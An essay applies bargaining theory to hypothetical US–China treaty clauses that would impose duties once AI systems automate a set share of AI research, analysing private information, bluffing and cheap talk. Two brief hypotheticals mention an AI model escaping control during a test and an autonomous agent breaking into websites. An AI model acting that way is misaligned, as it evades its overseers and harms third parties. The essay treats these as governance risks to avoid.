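# Bargaining with Private Information over AI Automation Triggers

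## What an AI automation trigger is and what states would bargain over

An AI automation trigger is a clause in an international agreement that brings duties into force once AI systems do an agreed amount of AI research. No government has signed an agreement with such a clause. It is meant to address the worry that laboratories will hand AI development over to AI systems, and that progress will then be too fast for anyone to supervise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research and produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. It cites independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated fall between 2028 and 2033.

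The United States and China are the most likely parties, since most frontier development happens there. Each would know things about its own laboratories that the other could not see, and each might gain in the talks by misstating them. James Fearon's 1995 account of war deals with states in this position, which hide or exaggerate their strength while they bargain. Political scientists developed that theory for armies and territory, so it needs some adapting to apply to triggers, starting with a definition of what the two sides would bargain over.

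A trigger has three parts: the measure, the level and the duties. In a hypothetical agreement, once AI systems lead half of the research at any American or Chinese laboratory, both governments must stop new training runs above a certain size and let inspectors into their data centres. The measure is the share of research that AI leads, the level is one half, and the duties are the cap and the inspections. States can bargain over each part and trade a concession on one for a concession on another. For example, a government might accept a low level if the duties are light. The theory is much easier to follow if states bargain over only one quantity, and the natural choice is the level. An early trigger is set at a low level of automation, and a late trigger at a high one.

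### What could serve as the measure

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, publishes the most literal candidate. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Two governments that adopted such an index would have to agree on what counts as leading a piece of research and who does the rating. They would also have to agree quickly, because an index that rises about 25 percentage points in six months could pass a treaty level while negotiators are still arguing about it.

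Another candidate is the length of task that a model can complete alone. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long each of a set of tasks takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already reached that point. A treaty threshold of, say, one working month could not be measured reliably until somebody builds longer tasks. A time horizon also doesn't show whether a laboratory is using the model to do its research.

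Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, tracks automation only indirectly, but it is attractive as a trigger because inspectors can count chips. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and that frontier development needs thousands of them. However, algorithms and data keep improving, so the same amount of compute yields a more capable model each year, and the level of automation that corresponds to a fixed number of FLOP would gradually rise.

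*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) describes a trade-off in choosing the conditions for loosening a treaty's limits, and the same trade-off applies to choosing between these measures. A good condition is accurate, meaning that it captures the risk the states care about, and verifiable, meaning that nobody can dispute when it has been met. Improving one usually makes the other worse. Of the three measures, the share of AI-led research is probably the most accurate and the hardest to verify, while compute is the least accurate and the easiest to verify. Finke ranks accuracy first, preserving national sovereignty second and verifiability third, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Verifiability seems to deserve a higher rank for a trigger between rivals who each have a reason to misreport.

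### Thresholds in published proposals

The published proposals that come nearest to a trigger each lack some part of it. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They want to halt progress before anyone builds an AI that could automate AI research, but they set their thresholds by training compute rather than by a measure of automation. Developers have already crossed the 10^24 threshold, which makes it too early to serve as a trigger. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The draft does have well-developed duties, including tracking new chips, restricting research, and a ban on keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (roughly $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

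In September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, came closer to the structure of a trigger. Its *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require both to take steps to slow development. The definition would start narrow and could widen later, but the proposal doesn't specify what to measure or what level would activate the trigger. The phrase came from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers took as a statement of Beijing's conditions for talks. CCTV first called for a line between real security threats and mere technological competition. It also insisted that any rules bind American companies as effectively as Chinese ones, which is a demand about the duties a trigger would impose.

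More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had by then signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter does not define a mechanism for doing so. Finke recommends the reverse of a trigger, with limits that apply for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions under which development could safely go further. Finke also looked at earlier treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Montreal Protocol on ozone, and found none that specifies criteria under which the whole treaty lapses. Negotiators would therefore have little precedent for using a measurement to decide when a treaty ends.

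### Where US–China talks stand

Official talks are at a much earlier stage than any of this. The US and Chinese governments held an AI dialogue in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks. After their next summit, in Washington in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with an exchange by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Chinese text has nearly the same content but uses the word AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts side by side.

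The incident channel needs its own trigger, so even a duty as light as a phone call raises the questions of what to measure and where to set the threshold. The governments have not published a trigger for it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely case was an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country.

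Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation that uses AI, and he presented this as one of the trip's main achievements. VOA did not find the understanding in any of the written statements released after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called for the two countries to work together so that AI "remains under human control", which is broader and vaguer. Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's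 *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips for China. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the new steps cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Government and press accounts up to late November give no sign that anyone has proposed a trigger based on automated research in these talks, and Trump continues to oppose what he calls "globalist regulation". Someone could still propose one, and the next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

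### Who wants an early trigger and who a late one

A state that is ahead and expects to stay ahead will want a late trigger. Until the duties start, it can use its lead to earn money or to build cyber and military capability. The lead may also widen, because the state with more automated research gets its next improvements sooner. The state behind wants an early trigger, which stops the leader while the gap is still small. Finke assumes that US models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up.

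How much an early trigger helps the state that is behind depends on whose progress activates it. If each state's duties start when its own laboratories reach the trigger level, the leader stops first and the rival continues until it catches up, after about seven months on Finke's figure. If both states' duties start as soon as either one reaches that level, a strict freeze would preserve the gap as it stood that day.

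Chinese state media and Scher and colleagues raise reasonable concerns about different treaties. The Chinese outlets seem to have something like the joint freeze in mind. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for moderation in frontier development in September 2026, China Daily described a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and Global Times described a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Scher and colleagues list giving up the US technological lead as a drawback of their own treaty, which would set the same ceiling for everyone.

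Under a joint freeze, a late trigger is still worse than an early one for the state behind if the gap grows as automation proceeds. If the state behind expects to overtake, the preferences swap, and the present leader should want to stop early. Such an expectation is plausible. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel reported by VOA that the United States has the advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The simplest case to analyse is still one where the leader prefers a late trigger and the follower prefers an early one.

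### What each side gets without a deal

In Fearon's model, states go to war when talks fail, but if talks about a trigger fail, the laboratories carry on working and the race continues. Bessent stated the official American position on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." One state may pull far ahead, or neither may, and either may lose control of its own systems. The race could also lead to war, though not automatically. Scher and colleagues list AI capabilities that undermine deterrence and reward striking first as one route to war.

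Failure is also less final than in a war, since the parties can meet again at the next summit. However, they cannot go back to triggers that have already been passed. Once a laboratory has automated 40 per cent of its research, the states can no longer set a future trigger at 30 per cent. They could only agree to start the duties at once or to make the laboratory undo some of its automation.

A state's no-deal value is what it expects to get if talks fail and the race goes on. It sets the worst terms the state would accept. Greater capability raises this value, because a state that expects to do well in the race gives up more by stopping, while fear of the technology lowers it. The Center for American Progress suggests that Chinese leaders probably see the greatest danger of uncontrollable AI as coming from an American laboratory that rushes out a model under commercial pressure. If so, China's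 no-deal value is lower than its engineering alone would indicate. The November chip restrictions, if they work, slow Chinese development, which lowers China's no-deal value and raises that of the United States, although neither government has presented them as a move in trigger talks.

Private information is whatever one state knows about its own capability, or its willingness to go without a deal, that the other cannot observe. Examples include an unreleased model and the true share of a laboratory's research that AI leads. Willingness may be even harder to observe. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that one specialist called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet,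 but cautions that some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. An American negotiator trying to judge how badly Beijing needs a deal has to rely on similarly ambiguous evidence.

Bargaining theorists model such uncertainty by giving a state several possible types. Two are enough for most purposes here. A strong state is level with its rival, and a weak one is behind. The state knows its own type, but its rival can only assign a probability to each type. The strong type has a higher no-deal value, so it will reject some triggers that the weak type would accept.

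## Why some trigger usually suits both states better than no agreement

Two states that fail to agree on a trigger go on racing, which harms both. If they could foresee roughly how the race would end, they could agree on a trigger that gives each about what the race would have given it, and both would avoid that harm. Fearon (1995) made this argument about war in *Rationalist explanations for war*. He showed that under broad conditions there is always a peaceful settlement that both states prefer to fighting, although many scholars had believed that states can reach a deadlock in which none exists. Anyone explaining a war therefore has to show why the states failed to find such a settlement or could not rely on it.

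### The bargaining range

Suppose that states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b.

On average, A would get p − a from a war, so it accepts any share above that. B would get 1 − p − b, so it accepts any division that leaves A no more than p + b. Both states prefer any share for A between p − a and p + b to fighting, and this interval is the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the sum of the two costs. If A is stronger, the range shifts in A's favour, but its width stays the same.

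In an example from Fearon, two players can split $100 if they agree on the shares. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each player on average, so neither should accept less than that, but any split that gives each at least $31 leaves both better off than a fight.

Whatever the outcome of a war, the two sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and keep what they spent on fighting. People often explain a war by saying that each side expected to gain more than it lost, but that shows only that war was better than getting nothing. Both players in the example expect to come out of a fight $30 ahead, and they should still split the money.

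### From a war to a race

In the case of triggers, the two states divide the advantage they can get from further AI development, including markets, cyber capability and military strength, instead of territory. The whole advantage equals 1, and the trigger's level determines how it is split. A is the state that gains from delay, so B gets a large share under an early trigger and a small one under a late trigger. The race replaces the war. Each state loses c by racing, and p is the share of the advantage that A expects to end up with.

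A common objection to agreements is that the leading state would lose its lead. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times. That is a good reason for the United States to refuse an early trigger, but a late enough trigger would preserve most of its lead and let it avoid the rest of the race.

Besides the risks of war and loss of control, c includes catastrophic misuse of AI, which *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists among the outcomes that would severely harm both sides. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds the waste of an arms race, since racing states put their AI resources to less useful purposes. Some strategists also expect states to attack a rival's data centres, with cyberattacks or even missiles, to stop it from reaching superintelligence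 first, an argument Delaney reviews in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

All of these costs count relative to the prize. Fearon points out that if two states have little to gain from beating each other, their costs in the model are large even when a war would do little damage. The size of the AI prize is disputed, and Fearon thinks people exaggerate it. His chapter in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He argues that AGI is unlikely to protect any state from nuclear retaliation, so the first to build it still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The United States has a vastly larger economy than North Korea but has not been able to coerce it into giving up its nuclear weapons. By contrast,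 *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's 1995 article to AI, gives a country that develops superintelligence alone a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If Fearon is right, the prize is smaller, c is larger in proportion, and the bargaining range is wider.

Formal work on AI rivalry supports parts of this translation, though it deals with other problems. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a joint pause in which both countries keep their strategic shares and avoid some risk of catastrophe and some development costs, so both gain. This is Fearon's saving in a different setting, but Gan assumes the payoffs rather than estimating them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts a later model of Fearon's to a state that may gain a decisive advantage from AI. To avoid a preventive attack, the state tries to convince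 its rival beforehand that it would not abuse that advantage. Neither paper models states dividing an advantage by choosing a trigger level, so the numbers below are only illustrations.

### An example with two types of rival

Both states know that A is advanced, but only B knows whether B is strong or weak. A strong B expects a share of 0.5 from a race, a weak B expects 0.2, and A would get the rest. Racing lowers each state's payoff by 0.1.

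A strong B has a no-deal value of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it accepts any trigger that gives it at least 0.4. A's no-deal value against a strong B is also 0.4, so A will concede up to 0.6. Against a weak B, A expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from the race and will concede only 0.3, while B accepts anything from 0.1 up. So some trigger suits both states whichever type B is, but no single trigger works in both cases, because the range for a weak B ends at 0.3 and the range for a strong B starts at 0.4.

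A therefore needs to know whether B is weak or strong. If A offers 0.2, a strong B will reject the offer. If A offers 0.4, both types will accept, but A keeps only 0.6, less than the 0.7 it would get from racing a weak B.

A more costly race makes this easier. The table shows the shares for B that both states would accept at three levels of c.

| Cost of racing to each state | Strong B | Weak B | Shares that suit A and both types of B |
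|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.30 | none |
| 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.35 only |
| 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.40 |

The two types of B differ by 0.3 in what they expect from a race, and the ranges meet once the two states' costs total at least 0.3. A would still like to know B's type, since a weak B would settle for less, but the talks can now succeed even if A never finds out.

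In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that considers a catastrophe as bad as winning the race is good would put the expected loss at 0.15 × 1 = 0.15, which is where the ranges meet. A state that thinks it twice as bad would put the loss at 0.3. Roussel and colleagues allow for such values because extinction or the collapse of civilisation would be far worse than losing a contest for supremacy. On these assumptions, a state's expected loss can easily exceed 0.15, but only if its government believes in the risk.

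The example unrealistically assumes that a given trigger leaves B the same share whether B is strong or weak. That is reasonable for land, but a freeze tends to preserve the positions that states already hold, so the same trigger would leave a strong B better off than a weak one. If a trigger left a strong B with 0.45 and a weak B with 0.25, it would fall inside both ranges even at a racing cost of 0.1, and A would not need to know B's type. Assuming fixed shares simplifies the example, but it probably makes agreement look somewhat harder than it would be.

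### Do the premises hold for triggers?

The example assumes that states are indifferent between a certain share of 0.5 and an even chance of everything or nothing. Fearon also allows for risk-averse states, and risk aversion widens the range of shares that both sides would accept. Suppose the race has a single winner and each state values a share at its square root, so the first part of the advantage matters most to it. At a cost of 0.1, a strong B would accept as little as 0.16, and A would concede up to 0.51 even to a weak B. Any share for B between those two figures suits A and either type of B.

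States that like to gamble have the opposite effect. If only dominance counts, and each state values a share at its square, then A and a strong B would each demand a share of about 0.63, which is impossible because the shares can't total more than 1. Fearon thinks leaders who like to gamble are rare because the loser of a war can lose its territory and its regime, and he names Hitler as a possible exception. This argument is weaker for AI, because a leader has less to fear from gambling on victory if nuclear weapons protect the loser of an AI race from conquest, as Fearon's later chapter argues. The risk of losing control of the technology should still deter most leaders.

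**Dividing the stakes.** The model requires a trigger for every possible share, or at least for one inside the range. In principle, states can set a trigger at any percentage of automated research, but in practice they can only use levels that inspectors can tell apart. At the pace Anthropic reported for 2026, its index rises about 4 percentage points a month. Suppose inspectors can verify only two triggers, which would give B 0.35 and 0.7. A strong B rejects the lower one, and A rejects the higher one.

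States can fill such gaps with side payments. Fearon notes that the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and that linking a dispute to other issues has the same effect. A could offer the trigger worth 0.35 to B and add something else that B values at 0.1. Washington and Beijing already bargain over several issues at once, and their new Board of Trade is meant to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Relaxing American chip controls would be an obvious concession to China, but the chips would also make China stronger, which could change what both sides expect from a later race. A lottery would work too. A coin toss between the two triggers gives B 0.525 on average, which both states prefer to racing if they don't mind the gamble. Fearon mentions Mafia families that shared out construction contracts this way, although a president would probably struggle to justify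 the method to Congress.

The level of a trigger also affects how much danger an agreement avoids. The example assumes that any agreement avoids the whole of c, but a very late trigger starts after the states have run much of the risk. Gan models an 18-month run from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. If so, any trigger before those months would avoid most of the danger, and the states could bargain mainly over how to divide the benefits. A trigger inside the last three months would avoid much less, and the range would shrink accordingly.

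The two governments may fear the race to different degrees. If a strong B sees no cost in racing while A still puts the cost at 0.1, B demands at least 0.5 and A concedes up to 0.6. This halves the range of possible agreements and shifts it in B's favour. Because the state that fears the race less gets better terms, both have a reason to appear unafraid.

The premise that racing has a net cost seems to be the weakest one when the argument moves from war to AI. Fearon can set aside states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, since there are few of them. But an AI race also produces medicines, profits and economic growth, and a trigger would delay some of these. A government that values them highly and doubts the danger may regard its cost of racing, c, as negative. If the two states' costs add up to less than zero, the bargaining range disappears.

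Roussel and colleagues recognise that governments act on the costs they perceive, and argue that these are rising. They cite expert statements, government actions and polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Such polls are weak evidence of the White House's beliefs and no evidence of Beijing's. Finke reasons that governments willing to negotiate limits at all probably take the risk seriously. That is plausible, but it means the model fits best once the states have already decided to talk.

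An agreement has its own costs, which reduce what each state saves by not racing. If racing costs each state 0.15 and monitoring costs each 0.05, a deal saves each only 0.1, and the ranges for strong and weak types separate again. In one of Gan's examples, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the start. Inspectors may also see military secrets, and a state might prefer an arms race to exposing them. *The Manhattan Trap* takes the optimistic view that a superintelligence treaty would benefit states so much that they would accept a fairly high risk of exposure.

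Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker that bears the full cost of a war. He says in a note that cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of war while the population bears the costs are very important in practice, but he leaves them out of his model. If the people who decide on a trigger bear only a fifth of the cost of racing, they act as though c were 0.02 instead of 0.1, and the range for a strong B shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.52.

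AI companies make this problem worse because they keep the profits of racing but share its dangers with everyone else. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in reaching superintelligence, and American companies have at least as much at stake. A government that listens mainly to its AI companies will accept fewer triggers than its citizens would.

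### What can still prevent a deal

Talks might fail even though a mutually acceptable trigger usually exists, and the obvious reason is that someone miscalculates. In the $100 example, two players certain of winning will each demand at least $80. Similarly, if B is strong but A believes B is weak, B demands 0.4 and A offers no more than 0.3.

Fearon accepts that such mistakes happen, but he rejects them as a complete explanation because the two sides could talk. He follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. Both would gain by sharing what they know, since a common estimate would reveal the bargaining range. The same applies to mistakes about willingness to fight. German leaders in 1914 could have asked Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. Russia did warn them, but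 they took little notice because they had expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight.

Fearon leaves out disagreements between people who have the same information but reason differently about a complicated world. He considers them entirely plausible, but they do not fit a theory of fully rational states. Such disagreements may matter more for AI than for war. Experts who read the same published research disagree about whether superintelligence would give its owner control of the world, so two governments could share all their information and still expect different outcomes from a race.

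Fearon finds only three explanations for why fully rational states would fail to agree. The first is that the stakes cannot be divided, which he finds the least convincing because states can usually make side payments or link other issues. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails, even when neither side has private information, because one side will later gain by breaking it. The third is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. A weak B that passes for a strong one can hold out for 0.4 or more, when A would otherwise concede at most 0.3, so A has little reason to believe B when it claims to be strong.

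## What each state knows privately and when it gains by misstating it

According to Game Theory 101's *How does incomplete information cause war?*, weak states always have an incentive to bluff, which makes their talk worthless. In talks over automation triggers, a state can also gain by understating how automated its research is, because admitting to high automation may force it to stop sooner and may alarm its rival. Whether a state gains by overstating or understating depends partly on what it is hiding.

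### Four kinds of private information

State B could be hiding how much of its research it has automated, how fast that share is rising, how much it fears a race, or what it would do with a lead.

A state's level of automation is part of its capability. In Fearon's model, capability determines the chance of winning, so it affects what both states expect from a fight. In the running example, A's no-deal value is 0.4 against a strong B and 0.7 against a weak one, so A can't tell what racing is worth to it until it knows B's type.

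The speed of progress also affects both states, but its effect comes later. Suppose B has automated 20 per cent of its research and the trigger is set at 50 per cent. At 4 percentage points a month, about the pace Anthropic reported for itself in 2026, B reaches the trigger in seven and a half months. At 1 point a month, it takes two and a half years. Inspectors could measure B's current level perfectly and still not know how soon it would reach the trigger.

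Fear of the race changes only B's own cost, and so only B's no-deal value. Uncertainty about this fear is less of an obstacle to a deal. In the running example, any share between 0.5 and 0.6 suits both A and a strong B, whether or not B fears the race. Private information about cost can still lead to war. Fearon shows that a state that isn't too afraid of fighting will usually risk demanding more than its rival may accept.

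The distinction is less clear for AI than for war. If B is afraid because one of its models escaped control during a test, hearing about the test should make A worry about its own models. A's no-deal value would then fall too.

How B would use a lead matters mainly to A. Suppose a strong B would use its lead to coerce A, lowering A's no-deal value by another 0.1 on average, to 0.3. A would then concede up to 0.7. B's own no-deal value hardly changes unless it expects to profit from the coercion. B could therefore get better terms by seeming menacing, but this would also give A a reason to sabotage B's data centres.

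| What B knows | Effect on B's no-deal value | Effect on A's no-deal value | Reason to claim more | Reason to claim less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | Higher level raises it | Higher level lowers it | Better terms | Later duties, fewer counter-measures |
| Speed of progress | Faster progress raises it | Faster progress lowers it | Better terms | A sees less need to act now |
| Fear of a race | More fear lowers it | None, unless A learns of a danger it shares | Persuading A that the danger is real | Better terms |
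| Aggressive plans for a lead | Little | Lowers it | A frightened rival concedes more | A is less likely to arm or attack |

A state's claim deserves more attention when it runs against the state's usual incentive. A state normally gets better terms by appearing unafraid, so *Qiushi*'s warning about an intelligence explosion is harder to dismiss as a bargaining move than a boast would be. The warning could still be a bargaining move, because a government that wants an early trigger gains by convincing its rival that AI is dangerous.

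### When overstating pays and when understating does

Suppose the two states split the gains from an agreement evenly by settling in the middle of the bargaining range. A strong B then gets 0.5 and a weak B gets 0.2. A weak B therefore gains 0.3 if A believes it is strong.

That figure assumes that a claim has no consequences outside the negotiations, but a trigger might give it some. If each state's duties start when its own laboratories reach the agreed level, a government that announces it has reached that level brings its own duties into force. A state that is at 30 per cent but claims to have reached a trigger level of 50 would have to stop about five months early if its true level were rising by 4 points a month.

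If stopping early reduces B's payoff by k, a weak B now gains 0.3 − k by passing for strong. That gain is 0.2 when k is 0.1 and zero when k is 0.3. When k is above 0.3, a strong B gains by passing for weak instead, because it gets 0.2 that way and only 0.5 − k if it admits its strength. At a k of 0.4, the gain is 0.1.

An early stop probably hurts a strong B more than a weak one, because the strong one has more automated research to shut down. Suppose the cost k is 0.2 for a weak B and 0.4 for a strong one. If A believes whatever B says, each type gains 0.1 by claiming to be the other. If the costs were swapped, both types would tell the truth.

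Economists call such opposing pulls countervailing incentives. In *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*, Lewis and Sappington (1989) studied them in a regulated company that knows its costs better than the regulator does. Aguirre and Beitia (2014) summarise the model in *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*. A company with a higher unit cost has a lower fixed cost, so overstating one means understating the other. Companies want to overstate their unit cost if it is low and understate it if it is high. The regulator's best policy gives the same terms to a range of companies in the middle, one of which earns nothing extra from its private information.

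A government is in a similar position if its claims affect both its share and the date its duties begin. The analogy suggests that negotiators could weaken the incentive to lie by choosing how much a declaration costs, and k is partly under their control. But the regulator in these models writes the contract alone, while the United States and China would both have to agree to the terms.

A state may also understate its strength to keep its opponent from taking counter-measures. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. If the Russians had known this, they might have made the concessions that Japan wanted. But they had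 no reason to believe an unsupported claim of Japanese strength, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have stopped working. Fearon thought it plausible that such concealment causes wars but noted that nobody had worked out the theory.

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) models a strong state that can gain by looking weak. The state makes a demand without its rival knowing how strong it is. If the rival rejects the demand, it decides whether to pay for more forces before the war, which are worth the money only against a strong opponent. During the talks, a strong state wants to look strong so that it can justify a large demand. If the talks fail, it would rather have looked weak, so that its rival doesn't arm. In the paper's equilibria, the strong state sometimes makes the large demand and sometimes copies the smaller demand of a weak state. The rival rejects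 the small demand less often, and arms only after rejecting the large one.

In an AI race, A could use a crash programme or tighter chip controls instead of additional forces. Suppose these measures cost A 0.1 and would reduce B's share of the race from 0.5 to 0.35 if B is strong, but only from 0.2 to 0.15 if B is weak. A gains 0.15 by acting against a strong B and 0.05 by acting against a weak one, so acting is worthwhile if A thinks B is more likely strong than weak. If the talks fail, a strong B avoids losing 0.15 by having kept A's estimate of the probability that B is strong below one half. In Slantchev's model the rival arms only after the talks have failed, but A could act during them, as the United States did with its November chip restrictions, so understating strength is more attractive here than in the model.

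Slantchev's historical case is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. In late November, the American command estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 UN troops. But China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, under orders to stand motionless whenever aircraft appeared. The secrecy made the counter-attack devastating but China's earlier warnings unconvincing. The case fits the model only if China would have preferred to keep the Americans away from its border without a fight. Slantchev considers the opposite assumption highly dubious.

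In trigger talks, then, a state's failure to demonstrate its capability doesn't prove that it is weak. Slantchev also suggests that democracies may be at a serious disadvantage because they find it harder to hide their resolve. The difference may be smaller for AI, since Chinese companies also publish a good deal about their models.

### Why talk alone settles little

Cheap talk means statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. Suppose A concedes more whenever B says it is strong. Both types of B will then say so, and A learns nothing from hearing it. Fearon proves a more general version. If an announcement affects neither side's payoffs, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept quiet. (He sets aside the case where A picks among demands at random.)

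The same argument applies when B gains by understating its strength, since every type of B would then claim to be weak. A also cannot recover the truth by assuming the opposite of what B claims. If A treated every boast as a sign of weakness, a weak B would stop boasting.

Fearon allows an exception for states that meet often in similar disputes and can build a reputation for honesty. Trade negotiators may be in that position. That reputation matters less in talks over automation triggers, because a state that gains a decisive lead by lying once may not need anyone to believe it afterwards.

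Talk carries some information when the two sides partly want the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models an informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. It shows that the sender always, in effect, reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. If the two sides settle on the most informative set of messages available, the receiver does better the more alike their preferences are.

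An example shows why the messages have to be coarse. Suppose A is deciding how much of its safety technology to share with B. B's level of automation is a number between 0 and 1 that only B knows. A wants to share an amount equal to that number, while B always wants 0.1 more. B cannot credibly report the exact number, because if A believed the report, B would add 0.1. But B can credibly say "low" or "high" if the border between them is at 0.3. If all levels are equally likely, A shares 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", the middle of each range. If B's level is exactly 0.3, B wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two amounts, so it is indifferent between the messages. B prefers "low" at any level below 0.3 and "high" at any level above it.

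If B wanted only 0.05 more than A, they could use three distinct messages. If it wanted 0.25 more, A would learn nothing from B's statements. Communication is harder still when they are dividing an advantage, because every type of B wants a larger share and A always wants to give a smaller one. Governments can therefore expect to learn more from each other's statements about accidents, which both want to prevent, than from statements about how advanced their laboratories are. For that reason, the new US–China incident channel would be a sensible place to start, although even an accident report can reveal capability.

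Talk may also be informative when states bargain over several issues. Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2010) models a crisis with two issues and finds that statements about resolve can dramatically change what a rival believes and does, even if the statements do not themselves affect payoffs. They cannot do this when there is only one issue. This is likely because pressing hard on one issue weakens a state's claim on the other, so it cannot exaggerate both at once. If Beijing said that it cared more about the trigger than about chip controls, Washington might learn something from the ranking, though it would learn little from hearing that Beijing cared about both. In Trager's model, states can sometimes convey even that they will fight unless they get their way on both issues.

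### Using secret knowledge gives it away

States reveal what they know through their actions as well as their words. Between 1965 and 1968, the game theorists Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied this under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Aumann 1995) collects the resulting papers. The work began with gradual disarmament, where neither side knew what an agreement would be worth to it because it was unsure of the other's arsenal and weapons technology. For instance, an American negotiator who didn't know how many missiles the Soviet Union had couldn't tell whether scrapping 100 of them would be a real concession. A trigger poses the same difficulty for a state that doesn't know how close its rival is to reaching it.

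In Aumann and Maschler's basic model, two players play the same game repeatedly, and only one of them knows which game it is. In a game equivalent to an example from Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (2018), one of two boxes is special, with even odds, and only the informed player knows which. Each round, both players choose a box, and the informed player wins a point from the other if both chose the special one.

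If the informed player picks the special box in the first round, it wins half a point on average. But that choice reveals the secret, so the opponent picks the other box from then on and the informed player wins nothing more. If the informed player instead ignores the secret and chooses at random, it wins a quarter of a point on average in every round. The two strategies have won the same amount on average after two rounds, and ignoring the secret is better from the third round on.

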